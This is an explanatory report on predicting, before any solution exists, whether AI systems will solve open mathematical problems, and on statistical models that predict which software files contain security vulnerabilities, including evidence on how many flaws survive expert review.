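# Predicting how hard an open problem will be for AI before a solution is known

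## What difficulty means when no solution is known

An open problem is a clearly stated question that nobody has answered. It may be a conjecture in mathematics, a research task with no known method, or whether a particular program contains a security flaw. AI systems solved a good number of open problems in 2026, some of them famous, and failed on many more. Before paying for an attempt, researchers would like to predict which open problems an AI system will solve.

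The website erdosproblems.com gives a sense of how hard that is. It collects questions that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised, and in August 2026 it listed 652 of them as open. Adamczewski and Bloom (who runs the site) point out in *FrontierMath Erdős* that people have put far more effort into some of the problems than others. Many of those that AI systems solved were obscure and forgotten, and small changes to well-known techniques were enough to solve them. Others had been the subject of many papers. One of these was the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart.

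A forecaster has to judge the difficulty of an open problem from what is visible beforehand, such as its age or the number of people who have tried it, because there is not yet a solution to examine for how hard it was to find. Nobody has a reliable rule for this yet. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) looked for a crisp classification of the problems that language models solve and did not find one.

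### Difficulty for AI

Terence Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, writes the claim that AI can do research mathematics as a sentence with blanks to fill in: some tool, at some expense, with some level of human supervision, will accomplish some tasks in some fields with some success rate. People who argue about the claim have often filled in the blanks differently. A claim that a problem is hard for AI has the same blanks, so this report defines difficulty for AI as the probability that a specified AI system will fail at a task within a specified budget and number of attempts. The system includes both the model and the software through which it acts.

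Adamczewski and Bloom filled in the blanks for 68 of the Erdős problems: one attempt per problem, at most $300 and 72 hours, no human help, and a proof or disproof written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. They also ran OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra on the same problems again under looser conditions, and those extra runs show how much hangs on the details. The model settled problem 74 in six attempts out of six, problem 1 in two out of four, and problem 548 in one out of three. If one try in three really is the success rate on problem 548, and the tries are independent, then its difficulty is 0.67 for a single attempt and only 0.30 for three, since two thirds multiplied by itself three times is about 0.30. Budget matters just as much. The cheaper of the two successes on problem 1 cost $405, so a strict $300 limit turns both into failures. (Three or four attempts give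 a very rough estimate, and these varied in budget and configuration.)

Estimating the probability of failure also requires data on failures. Tao complains that people announce successes but not failures, and often omit how many attempts and how much computing a result took. Nobody can compute a solve rate (problems solved divided by problems attempted) from such announcements. Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) did count failures in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*. They drew 200 conjectures at random from recent mathematics papers and gave each to a series of up to three GPT models. The models produced a candidate proof or counterexample for 125 of them, and 84% of the candidates survived a check by another instance of the same model. No expert checked the candidates, and Jenne and colleagues warn against reading the figure as a rate of newly solved problems.

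### Why people and machines find different things hard

People have left a long record of which problems defeat them, but difficulty for AI may not match it. Gowers suggests that language models should do well on problems that yield to trying many fairly ordinary ideas until one works, because they know a great deal of mathematics and work fast enough to make many failed attempts. People, for the moment, should do better where the solution is a surprising or conceptual argument that someone reaches only by digging into one problem for a long time. Gowers presents this as a guess, with some support from how experts have reacted to AI solutions. They are amazed at first, then recognise that a suitable specialist with the right small hint could have found the argument quite easily. If the guess is right, some problems have stood for decades mainly because no specialist happened to try the right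 known idea on them, and those may be easy for a model.

Studies of questions with known answers also find a gap between what is hard for people and what is hard for AI, though its size varies. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) estimated each question's difficulty for language models from which models got it right, then compared these estimates with human measures of difficulty, including expert ratings of easy, medium or hard. The two had little or no positive correlation on most of the question sets. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, the correlation was mostly absent or negative.

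*HUME* (2025) found more agreement. It compared human and model scores across 19 combinations of task and language, all of them about judging the meaning of short texts, and reported a rank correlation of 0.52. Rank correlation is 1 when two lists have the same order, 0 when their orders are unrelated, and −1 when one list reverses the other. Nineteen is a small sample. *HUME* also compared whole tasks rather than single questions, and averaging over many items removes noise, so both findings can be true. Neither study involved open problems, where agreement could be higher or lower.

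A forecaster could instead ask a model how hard a problem is. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) tested this on exam questions and found that the models' estimates agreed more with one another than with how students had fared. Larger models were not reliably better. For open mathematics, a more direct test comes from Jenne and colleagues, who had a model score every conjecture in advance for how viable a near-term solution looked. Conjectures for which the solvers later produced a proof averaged 0.34, and those that stayed unresolved averaged 0.26. The difference is statistically significant, but the two groups overlap so much that the score is a poor guide to any single conjecture.

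### What a forecaster may look at

An ex-ante feature is a property of a task that can be observed before anyone has solved it. For a mathematical problem, candidate features include its age, expert ratings of its difficulty, and prior scrutiny, which is the amount of serious human effort already put into it. For software, they include how complex the code is and how often people have found defects in it. Other properties can be observed only after the task is solved, such as the length of the proof or the number of lines a programmer had to change to fix a flaw.

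Even if AI systems solved problems with two-page proofs far more often than problems with fifty-page proofs, this would not help predict the difficulty of an open problem, which has no known proof to measure. A forecast that uses proof length relies on part of the answer, so its accuracy on solved problems is no evidence that it will work on open ones. Using such features amounts to cheating, even when it is unintentional, and some predictors for coding tasks do this by drawing on the reference solution.

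It can be hard to notice when a predictor of difficulty depends on knowing the solution. Gowers observes that the most famous problems that language models have solved almost all fell to counterexamples rather than proofs. A forecaster can't use this directly to pick problems, because nobody knows whether an open conjecture has a counterexample until someone settles it. The forecaster can check whether experts believe the conjecture, but experts are sometimes neutral or wrong. The applied mathematician Tamara Kolda, in *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, suggests that a model's chance of success grows with how common the general approach is in the literature. Measuring how common the approach is requires knowing which approach will solve the problem. Expert ratings of difficulty have a similar weakness if experts give them after a solution appears, because a specialist who has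 read the solution and found it unsurprising will rate the problem as easier than they would have before.

Even the label "open" needs a date. Jenne and colleagues filtered their conjectures twice to remove those already settled, and still found nine candidate proofs for conjectures that a later preprint had resolved. The first model in their series could search the web, so on those it may have been reading the answer. (In three of the nine cases it gave an independent argument anyway.)

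Evidence from a failed attempt falls between the two kinds of feature. A forecaster may fairly use it to predict the next attempt, but not the first. Jenne and colleagues found that neither a longer write-up nor one with more proved lemmas and theorems was a sign that a stronger model would solve the problem. The unresolved attempts typically contained five to eight statements with proofs and seemed nearly complete, but later models sometimes judged a central step to be false.

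Features that are fair to use, such as a problem's age, can still mislead. Age is easy to look up, but a forecaster usually wants to know how much scrutiny a problem has had, and an old problem may have had almost none. In the first two rounds of Jenne and colleagues' experiment, the reviewing model classed about 60% of the counterexamples that survived review as off-the-shelf, meaning that a specialist would have them on a standard list of things to try. The trivial group, the simplest object in its branch of algebra, refuted one conjecture in number theory. Some of these conjectures had probably never had a serious attempt. In other cases, a conjecture's authors had left out a condition they took for granted, so the model refuted the conjecture as written but not as intended.

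### Unsolved so far

Testing a forecast means comparing it with outcomes, but for open problems the outcome "unsolved" is provisional, because the problem may be solved later. Statisticians call this censoring, which means that the record ends before any solution has been found.

The extra runs on the Erdős problems show how censoring affects a score. Under the official rules, GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. In other attempts or at higher cost it solved three more, including problem 1, which dates from 1931 and which Erdős called perhaps his first serious problem. A forecaster who had called those three likely to be solved would have looked wrong on the official result and right soon afterwards. A failed attempt is therefore best recorded as a lower bound on the problem's difficulty ("not solved by this system in one attempt at $300") rather than as proof that the problem is too hard. Similarly,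 a software file with no recorded flaws may still contain flaws that nobody has found.

Censoring can also make a forecast look more accurate than it is. If researchers use less computing power on problems that look hopeless, those problems will stay open partly because they received less effort, and pessimistic forecasts will appear to have been right.

Some tasks will never be solved, because no solution of the required form exists. A whole number is "powerful" if every prime that divides it divides it at least twice. The numbers 8 and 9 are both powerful, but mathematicians conjecture that three consecutive powerful numbers never occur. If the conjecture is true, no system could pass a benchmark task that asked for three, whatever its budget. Some benchmarks of open problems include tasks known to carry this risk. Adamczewski and Bloom largely avoid the risk by accepting a proof of either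 the conjecture or its negation. The one exception they note is a statement that can be neither proved nor refuted from the axioms underlying Lean.

An impossible task and a very hard one can leave the same record of repeated failures. First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, avoids this ambiguity by using problems that its contributors have solved but not published. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes how the project asks contributors to estimate each problem's difficulty in advance, for example by recording how long the solution took. This approach limits the project to a small supply of problems with short proofs, which may no longer be hard enough. In October 2026, First Proof (2026) reported that the best system had solved nine of the ten problems and that at least one system had solved each of them.

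### From a record of attempts to a number

Where many systems have attempted many tasks, item response theory turns the record into a difficulty score. Psychologists developed it for exams. It places solvers and tasks on one scale, and in its simplest version each solver has one number, ability, and each task has one number, difficulty:

P(success) = 1/(1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is one half. A system with ability 1 has a chance of 1/(1 + exp(2)), or about 12%, on a task of difficulty 3. A later system with ability 3 would have an even chance on the same task.

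Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, fitted this formula to the results of 497 AI agents on 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks, in areas including coding, mathematics and web browsing. They then tried to predict the fitted difficulties from the task descriptions alone, partly to save computation. They estimate that, for a benchmark of 100 tasks with ten attempts each, prediction uses about a twenty-fifth of the tokens (the units of text a model processes) that running the agents would.

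The formula works well on such data because a little over half of the attempts succeeded. But when every system has failed on a task, as can happen with open problems, raising the assumed difficulty always improves the fit, so the estimate is finite only with an extra assumption about which values are plausible. Two problems that the same systems have tried and failed to solve get the same score, even if one will be solved soon and the other will stay open for a century. Forecasters therefore cannot use the record of attempts to rank the problems they most want ranked, and have to rely on ex-ante features instead. Krsteski and Meyer note that an overly strict grader or an impossible task can also raise the fitted difficulty.

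### Scoring a forecast

The most widely used score for a predictor is AUC, the probability that the predictor ranks a randomly chosen positive case (such as a solved problem or a vulnerable file) above a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect predictor scores 1.

AUC depends on what one counts as a case. Earlier work counted each attempt as a case and scored it as the agent's ability minus the task's predicted difficulty. Krsteski and Meyer replaced the predicted difficulties with one constant, and the AUC was still 0.715. Strong agents succeed more often than weak ones, so ability alone separated many of the successes from the failures. Giving each task the average difficulty of its benchmark raised the AUC to 0.806, even though all tasks in the same benchmark then had the same predicted difficulty.

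Rank correlation within each benchmark is a stricter test. By that measure, their best predictor scored 0.399, and 0.225 on benchmarks it had not seen in training. A task description therefore gives some information about difficulty, but much less than an AUC of 0.8 would suggest, and a good part of that information does not carry over to new kinds of task.

AUC and rank correlation depend only on the order of the stated probabilities, not on whether they are right. A forecaster is calibrated if the probabilities match how often problems get solved, so that about one in ten of the problems given a 10% chance are solved. A calibrated forecaster can still be useless for choosing problems. Giving each of the 68 Erdős problems a 3% chance would have been almost perfectly calibrated on the official run, in which two were solved, but would not have helped to predict which two. Calibration is also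 hard to check when successes are rare. A forecaster who gave every problem a 6% chance would have expected about four solutions, but even if 6% had been correct and the problems independent, the chance of two or fewer solutions would have been more than one in five.

Rare positives cause a further problem, which matters most in the search for software flaws. When a predictor flags files as suspicious, its recall is the share of vulnerable files that it flags, and its precision is the share of flagged files that are vulnerable. Precision depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of all files that are vulnerable.

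Suppose that 30 of 1,000 files are vulnerable, a base rate of 3%, and that a model has 80% recall and wrongly flags 20% of the clean files.

| | Vulnerable | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 24 | 194 | 218 |
| Not flagged | 6 | 776 | 782 |
| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

The model finds 24 of the 30 vulnerable files but also flags 194 clean ones, so its precision is 11% (24 of 218). If 300 of the 1,000 files were vulnerable, the same error rates would give a precision of 63%. The AUC would be 0.80 in both cases (counting ties as half), because AUC does not depend on the base rate.

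Whether 11% is bad depends on how much a false alarm matters. A reviewer who picked 218 files at random would expect to find six or seven of the vulnerable ones, so the model yields almost four times as many for the same work. Someone with time to read only 20 of the files it flags could expect about two real flaws, but would have no way of telling beforehand which files contain them.

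## Predicting which code contains vulnerabilities

Software security has the oldest record of forecasts based on features known in advance. A large program has thousands of files, far more than its security reviewers can read closely, so researchers have built vulnerability prediction models, which rank files or larger components by how likely they are to contain a security flaw. The features include how long a file is, how often programmers have changed it and how many people have worked on it. The main studies date from 2007 to 2014, well before AI systems searched code for flaws on any scale, so they test whether such features predict what human experts later found.

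### How a model is trained and tested

To train a model, researchers need examples of files that had flaws. *Predicting Vulnerable Software Components* (Neuhaus, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2007) collected them automatically for Mozilla, the open-source project behind the Firefox browser. Mozilla announces fixed vulnerabilities in security advisories, which link to numbered bug reports. Programmers usually quote the bug number in the note they attach to a code change, so searching these notes finds the files they changed to remove the flaw. By January 2007, 134 advisories pointed to 302 bug reports, and the method traced 280 of the reports to code. Of Mozilla's 10,452 components (usually a source file together with its header file), 424, or about 4%, had needed at least one security fix.

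The next step is to measure the features of every file and fit a formula that connects them to the flaws. Several of the studies use logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

P(vulnerable) = 1/(1 + exp(−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)))

Here x₁ might be the number of changed lines and x₂ the number of programmers. Fitting means choosing the weights b that best reproduce which files had flaws. The curve is the same as in item response theory, but its input comes from measured features rather than a record of attempts, so it can be calculated for a file nobody has examined.

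The fair way to test a vulnerability prediction model is on a later release than those it was trained on. Lomio, Iannone and De Lucia (2022) describe the aim as learning from the change history of earlier releases to estimate which unseen files will turn out to be vulnerable in future ones. Most studies have used an easier test, training the model on a random selection of files from a single release (two thirds, say) and testing it on the rest. Because both sets of files come from the same period, this test shows whether vulnerable files resemble one another, but not whether last year's flaws help to predict next year's. Among the five main studies, only Shin, Meneely and colleagues, in *Evaluating Complexity, Code Churn, and Developer Activity Metrics* (2011), tested models on later releases, and they could do so for only one of their two programs.

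### What a file connects to

Neuhaus and colleagues looked for a link between the number of flaws in a component and properties such as its complexity, and did not find one. What vulnerable components did have in common was the other code they used. Programs are built from parts that import one another's services, and some imports were strongly associated with trouble: of the 14 components that imported one particular file, 13 had needed a security fix. The researchers trained one model on imports and another on the functions that each component calls, and tested both on 40 random splits. The import model flagged 45% of the vulnerable components. Of the components that the function-call model flagged, 70% were vulnerable. (Later papers quote the two figures together, as though one model had achieved both.)

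Neuhaus and colleagues suggest that imports help predict vulnerabilities because they indicate what a component does, and some tasks are riskier than others. Importing a file is not thought to cause the flaw itself. The four Mozilla components with the most security fixes all dealt with scripts, small programs that a web page runs inside the browser. Scripts had repeatedly bypassed the browser's restrictions on them.

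*Searching for a Needle in a Haystack* (Zimmermann, Nagappan and Williams, 2010) found a similar result for the binaries of Windows Vista, the compiled files that make up the installed system. Vista had more than 40 million lines of code, and the public database of vulnerabilities listed only 66 for it by April 2009. The researchers measured each binary's complexity, code changes, dependencies and test coverage, and which engineers had worked on it. Every feature's rank correlation with the number of vulnerabilities was below 0.3. The highest correlations were for the number of edits (0.292) and the total number of lines (0.281).

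Weak correlations can still be somewhat useful when a model combines them. In the median random split, the best models built from one group of features had a precision of 67%, and a model that used all of them had a recall of about 20%. Zimmermann and colleagues then tried a model that used only which other binaries each binary depended on. Its precision was slightly lower, at 60%, but its recall doubled to 40%. As with Mozilla, their explanation is that dependencies identify, for example, the binaries that connect to the internet, which a count of lines or edits cannot do.

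### Complexity, churn and developer activity

Shin and colleagues compared three groups of features, 28 in all. Complexity covers a file's size, how much its logic branches and how it is tied to other files. Code churn is how much the file changed over a period. Developer activity covers how many people changed the file and what else they were working on. They studied 34 releases of Firefox, merged into 11 groups, and Red Hat's distribution of the Linux kernel. In both programs, fewer than 1.4% of files had a known vulnerability.

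For Firefox, each model was trained on three consecutive groups of releases and tested on the next. Models based on churn, on developer activity or on all three kinds of feature flagged between 68% and 88% of the vulnerable files, and between 17% and 26% of the others. Models based on complexity alone did nearly as well by this measure. But complex files tend to be long, so flagging them saves reviewers less reading. Compared with picking files at random, the complexity models reduced the number of lines to read by at most 7%, and in the worst case slightly increased it. The other models reduced it by between 16% and 42%.

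The differences between features were larger for the kernel. Only one release was available, so Shin and colleagues tested on random splits. They set a target of finding at least 70% of vulnerable files (the recall) while flagging at most 25% of clean ones. Models based on churn or developer activity met the target in more than half of 100 runs, while models based on complexity never did. A file's history was thus a better guide than its structure, at least for the complexity measures the researchers collected. Similarly, *Improving Vulnerability Prediction of JavaScript Functions Using Process Metrics* (2021) found that adding features from the change history to a model that already had structural ones improved it, mainly by raising recall.

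Even the better models had low precision. In one Firefox release of about 11,000 files, the combined model flagged 2,640, and less than 3% of those (fewer than 80 files) had a known flaw. Shin and colleagues calculate that an engineer who spent one day on each flagged file would need more than seven years.

The low base rate accounts for part of this, and so does the way the researchers trained the model. Because they had so few vulnerable files to learn from, they randomly discarded clean files until the two groups were the same size. In data balanced like this, a predicted probability of 0.5 means that a file is as likely to be vulnerable as the average file in the real program, where the chance is around 1%. The model flags every file above 0.5, so it flags every file that looks riskier than average. Zimmermann and colleagues kept the real proportions, so 0.5 meant an actual even chance,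 and their models flagged few binaries and missed most of the vulnerable ones. Much of the difference between the two papers' results (high precision and low recall on Windows, the reverse on Firefox) probably comes from these different effective thresholds, rather than from which features work.

Testing on later releases also exposed sudden drops in performance in two of the eight Firefox tests, which random splits would have hidden. Shin and colleagues suspect that one drop occurred because the number of vulnerable files had jumped after a quiet period, so the model had learned from a pattern that no longer held. They found no explanation for the other.

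### Does it help to have many developers?

In the Red Hat kernel, files that nine or more developers had changed were 16 times as likely to have a vulnerability as files with fewer developers, according to Zimmermann and colleagues' summary of Meneely and Williams (2009). The study tested two opposing ideas. One is the open-source saying that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", which Eric Raymond called Linus' law. It implies that a file many people have worked on should be safer than one few have touched. The other idea, which the result supports, is that having too many developers work on a file makes it less safe.

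The predictor is weaker than a ratio of 16 suggests, because the ratio applies to few files. Meneely re-examined the same kernel in *Investigating the Relationship between Developer Collaboration and Software Security* (2011), using vulnerability reports up to 2010. Of the files with at least nine developers, 44% were vulnerable, compared with 3% of the rest, but they made up fewer than a tenth of all vulnerable files (about 27 of 284). Lowering the threshold to four developers catches 53% of the vulnerable files, but only 11% of the files that meet it are vulnerable.

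It is also unclear why the number of developers matters. Files with many developers get changed more often, and each change can introduce a mistake. In Meneely's data, the vulnerable kernel files averaged 14 recorded changes, compared with 4 for the others. Zimmermann and colleagues, who found a modest correlation for Vista, suggest that knowledge of the code is lost when engineers leave the company. Their figures provide little support for this, since the correlation was hardly higher for engineers who had left (0.270) than for those who had stayed (0.261).

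Linus' law could explain these results. If more flaws are found when more people look at a file, the most-watched files will have the most known flaws, even if their code is no worse than the code in other files. The studies cannot rule this out because they count only the flaws that people found.

### Letting the algorithm choose the features

Text mining avoids the need for someone to choose which metrics to compute, a choice they may make badly. A program splits each file into names, keywords and punctuation marks and counts how often each one occurs. A learning algorithm then finds which counts are associated with vulnerabilities. In *Predicting Vulnerable Components* (2014), Walden, Stuckman and Scandariato compared text mining with metrics of size, complexity and coupling (how closely a file is tied to others), using old versions of three web applications and testing on random splits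 of each.

| Application | Files with a known flaw | Recall, metrics | Recall, text | Precision, metrics | Precision, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drupal 6.0 | 62 of 202 | 76.9% | 80.5% | 52.0% | 57.1% |
| PHPMyAdmin 3.3 | 27 of 322 | 66.3% | 73.7% | 13.2% | 14.3% |
| Moodle 2.0 | 24 of 2,942 | 70.4% | 80.0% | 1.8% | 2.3% |

Text mining had higher recall on all three applications, although the difference was not statistically significant for PHPMyAdmin. Precision depended much more on the application than on the method, and it was higher when a larger share of the files was vulnerable. For Moodle, the text model flagged about 840 files, which included 19 of the 24 vulnerable ones.

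The metrics in this comparison all describe the code as it stood. Walden and colleagues did not include churn or the number of developers, which had done best in Firefox and the kernel, so text mining beat the weaker kind of metric. The two approaches also seem to pick up different things. *Combining Software Metrics and Text Features for Vulnerable File Prediction* used both on the same three applications and improved on the best earlier results by 47% on average. (The measure was F1, an average of precision and recall that is low if either one is low.)

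### Past flaws as a guide to future ones

Neuhaus and colleagues concluded from Mozilla data that past vulnerability reports are a poor predictor of future ones, contrary to security engineers' long-held assumption that code with past vulnerabilities will have more. In the data, 292 components had needed fixes for a single advisory and only 132 for two or more.

The conclusion does not follow, because a component with one report can still be far more likely to get another than a component with none is to get its first, even if most vulnerable components have only one. The paper's follow-up figures suggest this happened. In the first seven months of 2007, Mozilla changed 149 components in response to new advisories. Of the 424 components that had already had a security fix before January 4, 81 (19%) needed another, compared with 68 (0.7%) of the roughly 10,000 that had not. A component with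 a past fix was therefore about 28 times as likely to need a new one.

A list of every component with a past flaw would have caught 54% of the components that next needed fixes, with a precision of 19% and no machine learning. Predicting later flaws is also a harder test than the random splits used for the import and function-call models. Neuhaus and colleagues are right, though, that such a list misses components with no recorded flaws, which made up nearly half of the components that needed fixes.

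Their model had some success in predicting which components contained undiscovered flaws. Saarland University, where most of the team worked, published a list of ten components the model had picked, and later reported that five of them had since needed security fixes. Ten is a tiny sample, but ten components picked at random would probably have included none that needed fixes.

Records of ordinary, non-security bugs also help somewhat in predicting vulnerabilities. Meneely describes a study in which Gegick and colleagues used metrics from reliability research to predict vulnerabilities in a Cisco product. The 9% of components that their model ranked highest contained 57% of the vulnerable ones, though about half of the components it picked had no known vulnerability. The overlap between bugs and vulnerabilities is limited. Shin and colleagues report that in Firefox 2.0 only 13% of the files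 with known faults also had a known vulnerability.

### Using a model on another project

A new project has no past vulnerabilities to train a model on, so it would need a model trained on other projects. Researchers disagree about whether this works. Meneely tested it using four measures of developer activity in the Red Hat kernel, the programming language PHP and Wireshark, a tool for inspecting network traffic. Each model learned from two of the projects and predicted the vulnerable files in the third. On average, the models found 42% of the vulnerable files by flagging 7.5% of all files, about as well as models trained on the same project. Compared with those models, recall rose from 32% to 48% for the kernel but fell for the other two projects. It is surprising that anything carried over, since the kernel had 557 developers and Wireshark had 19.

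Walden and colleagues got much worse results, which they call "generally poor". They trained a model on each of their three web applications and tested it on the other two. In the best case, a model based on metrics found 70% of the vulnerable files in Moodle by flagging 36% of all files, about twice as many as a random selection of the same size would find. The same model did little better than chance on PHPMyAdmin, finding 66% by flagging 49%. They suggest that the applications had different kinds of flaw. The most common kind in PHPMyAdmin let an attacker run scripts in another user's browser, while the most common kind in Moodle let users do things they had no permission to do.

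One possible explanation for both results is that the number of people who have changed a file means much the same thing in any project, while the structure and vocabulary of risky code depend on what the program does. But each result comes from only three programs, and Meneely's were all written in C, so the difference may be due to which programs the researchers happened to pick.

### Objections from practice

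A later replication on two Windows releases again reached about 75% precision and about 20% recall for binaries. But a single binary often has more than a million lines of code, so knowing that one is probably vulnerable does not help a reviewer much. The engineers wanted predictions for individual source files, but at that level precision fell below 50% and recall stayed below 20%.

Neuhaus and colleagues defend imperfect predictions by comparing the model's list with components picked at random. With a base rate of 4% and a precision of 65%, a component from the list is about sixteen times as likely to be vulnerable as one picked at random, however many flaws the list misses. The ranking of the Vista binaries was useful in the same way, since between 42% and 62% of the ten highest-ranked binaries were vulnerable, depending on the features used. The argument is weak because it assumes that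 every component takes equally long to check, but risky components tend to be large, as the complexity models for Firefox showed.

Another approach is to look for features more closely related to security. *Approximating Attack Surfaces with Stack Traces* (2015) tried this on Windows 8. A system's attack surface is all the paths by which untrusted data can get in or out, and mapping it by hand takes an expert a great deal of work. The study approximated it with Windows crash records, which list the code that was running when a program crashed. The 48.4% of binaries that appeared in these records contained 94.6% of the known vulnerabilities. Half of the system is still too much to inspect, but a security team could use the result to decide which binaries to leave until last.

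*Process-based Indicators of Vulnerability Re-Introducing* (2025) restates the finding that complexity, churn and developer activity can indicate vulnerabilities, and notes that open-source projects have made little use of such metrics. It focuses on vulnerabilities that return after programmers have fixed them, and extends existing datasets with the later changes that fixed them again.

Another objection is that these tests may use information that was unavailable at the time of the forecast. On the day of a release, a model can learn only from flaws that people have already found, but researchers usually collect the reports years later and label old releases with everything found since. Shin and colleagues collected theirs in August 2008, for releases going back about four years, so the training data for the earlier tests may include flaws that nobody knew about when the tested release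 came out. This could matter a great deal, because flaws stay hidden for a long time. In the web applications that Walden and colleagues studied, the median time from a flaw's appearance to its fix was 871 days. A model trained only on the labels available at the time would have learned from many vulnerable files marked as clean, and would probably have done worse than the published scores suggest. Some researchers have responded by designing methods that cope with bad labels. *Learning from What We Know* (2020), for example, presents TROVON, a method for making predictions from noisy historical data.

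Random splits can also inflate scores by putting one copy of a flaw in the training data and another in the test data, so that the model is tested on something it was trained on. Such copies arise because programmers copy code and because a single flaw may need fixes in several files. Walden and colleagues excluded three Moodle vulnerabilities because they were copies of others. The risk is greater for neural networks that learn their features from the code itself, because a network with enough capacity can memorise whole passages. *Learning from What We Know* includes one such network among the methods it compares with TROVON.

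### What the label measures

Better data handling could address most of these objections, but not the problem of how files are labeled. In all of these studies, a "vulnerable" file is one in which somebody found, reported and fixed a flaw, and a "clean" file is one in which nobody has done so yet. Meneely prefers the word "neutral" for this reason. Neuhaus and colleagues encountered the problem in 35 Mozilla components that shared three imports. Thirty-four of them had needed security fixes, and the researchers could not tell whether the remaining one was sound or had a flaw nobody had found yet. Some flaws never enter the record, since people who discover one may keep it secret or sell it.

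Undiscovered flaws bias the data as well as adding noise, because people search some files harder than others. Whatever attracts people to a file therefore becomes part of the target the model predicts. If two groups of files are equally flawed but reviewers have searched one much harder, that group will tend to have more recorded flaws.

| | Heavily searched | Lightly searched |
|---|---|---|
| Files | 1,000 | 1,000 |
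| Files that had a flaw | 100 | 100 |
| Flaws found and fixed | 60 | 10 |
| Flaws still there | 40 | 90 |

Using any feature that distinguishes the two groups, a model trained on the known flaws would rate the heavily searched files as six times as risky. For a reviewer looking for new flaws, this ranking is backwards, because more than twice as many flaws remain in the files the model rates as safe. Earlier searches raise a file's predicted risk while reducing the number of flaws left in it.

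Nobody knows how closely real software resembles this example. Several features that predicted vulnerabilities well in these studies are suspect because they may also attract people looking for vulnerabilities. People pay attention to files that many developers work on and that change often, and they examine code that crashes. A reviewer who has just fixed one flaw is likely to look for others nearby. Shin and colleagues argue that Firefox and the Red Hat kernel are so widely used that the list of known vulnerabilities should be reasonably complete. Even if that is true of each program as a whole, its files may not all have received the same attention.

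Testing on a later release doesn't solve the problem either. If reviewers in the example keep searching the same places, most of the next flaws they find could again come from the heavily searched group, and the model would appear to have forecast them successfully. Likewise, the Mozilla components with a bad record may have been worse than the others, or people may have kept going back to them. The count of later fixes is compatible with both explanations.

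A search that treats all code alike would help. Meneely mentions an earlier study by Walden and colleagues of 14 web applications, which counted flaws with a static analyser, a program that scans source code for known kinds of mistake and applies the same rules to every file. Complexity, size and churn still correlated somewhat with the density of flaws, and all three did about equally well. The correlations varied greatly between applications, and the best was 0.31, close to the highest figures for Vista. So the modest signal in these features is probably not just a product of where people looked. However, the evidence covers only the mistakes that a scanner has rules for, and subtle flaws that take an expert to find may be distributed differently.

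## AI-found flaws in code and ciphers that experts had already reviewed

In 2026, AI systems found flaws in some of the most carefully reviewed software in the world and in a signature scheme that was a candidate for a US standard. Expert review removes flaws, so years of it might leave little for an AI system to find. Whether the 2026 finds make prior scrutiny a poor predictor of difficulty for AI depends on how many flaws human review usually leaves behind and how often the AI systems searched and found nothing.

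### How many flaws survive review

The developers of OpenBSD, an operating system, have long put security first, and in the 1990s they audited its code extensively and repaired numerous flaws. In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter (2006) counted 140 vulnerabilities found between May 1998 and November 2005. Of these, 87 were already in the code at the start of that period, so they had either escaped the audit or arrived just after it. Half of the 87 surfaced within 961 days, or about 2.6 years. That is a lower bound on the median lifetime, since other flaws of the same age were probably still hidden.

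Reports of these old flaws became rarer, falling from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second. Ozment and Schechter fitted a statistical model to the gaps between reports, which implied one report about every 20 days at the start and one every 42 days at the end. Using the model, they estimated that seven and a half years of public attention to an already audited system had uncovered 67.6% of the old flaws, leaving about 42. The estimate is rough because they could not measure how hard people were looking, and a loss of interest would also have made reports rarer.

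Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004) had found even less progress. For three of the four operating systems studied, the data could not rule out that people were finding flaws at a constant rate. Later evidence is more favourable to review. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?* by Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD record to 22 years, added nine years of Firefox, and concluded that both become less vulnerable with time.

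*How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) is the largest study of how long flaws last. It used the change histories of 11 open-source projects to estimate the time between the change that introduced a vulnerability and the change that fixed it, for more than 5,400 vulnerabilities. The mean was about 1,500 days, or roughly four years. The mean varied by project, from about two years in Chromium, the code behind Google's Chrome browser, to nearly nine years in Tcpdump, a program that records network traffic. In OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, it was about seven years.

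The lifetimes closely followed an exponential distribution, in which the chance that someone fixes a flaw in the next year does not depend on how long the flaw has already survived. With a mean of 1,501 days, that chance is 1 − exp(−365/1501), or about 22%. A ten-year-old flaw would be as likely to be fixed in the coming year as a one-year-old flaw, so a flaw's age would not indicate how hard it is to find.

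This conclusion may be too strong, because the data include only flaws that someone eventually found, and the hardest ones may still be undiscovered. Even so, when an AI system finds a flaw that is more than a decade old, the flaw's age alone is weak evidence that it was hard to find. Some flaws would last that long by chance even if every flaw were equally easy to find.

An old program can also contain new code. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that the average age of the flaws fixed in a given year rose by about 43 days per year. They think the more likely explanation is that projects introduce flaws about as fast as they remove them. A program reviewed for decades can therefore still contain many flaws that few reviewers have had a chance to see.

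### What one more find costs

Much of the scrutiny that software receives is automated. In fuzzing, for example, a tool feeds a program enormous numbers of generated inputs and checks for crashes. By 2020, Google had been fuzzing its own software and many open-source projects on more than 25,000 machines for over three years, and had found about 16,000 bugs in Chrome alone.

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, measured what extra computing power buys. They ran two popular fuzzers on almost 300 programs. Finding the same bugs in half the time took twice as many machines, as one would expect. But finding more bugs in the same time was far more expensive, because each additional bug multiplied the number of machines needed. If one more bug requires twice the machines, ten more require 1,024 times as many. The bugs that many inputs trigger turn up first, and those that are left need rarer and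 rarer inputs. (Böhme and Falk simulated the extra machines by speeding up the clock on real runs. They assumed that the machines could share their findings at no cost, so the true price is probably higher.)

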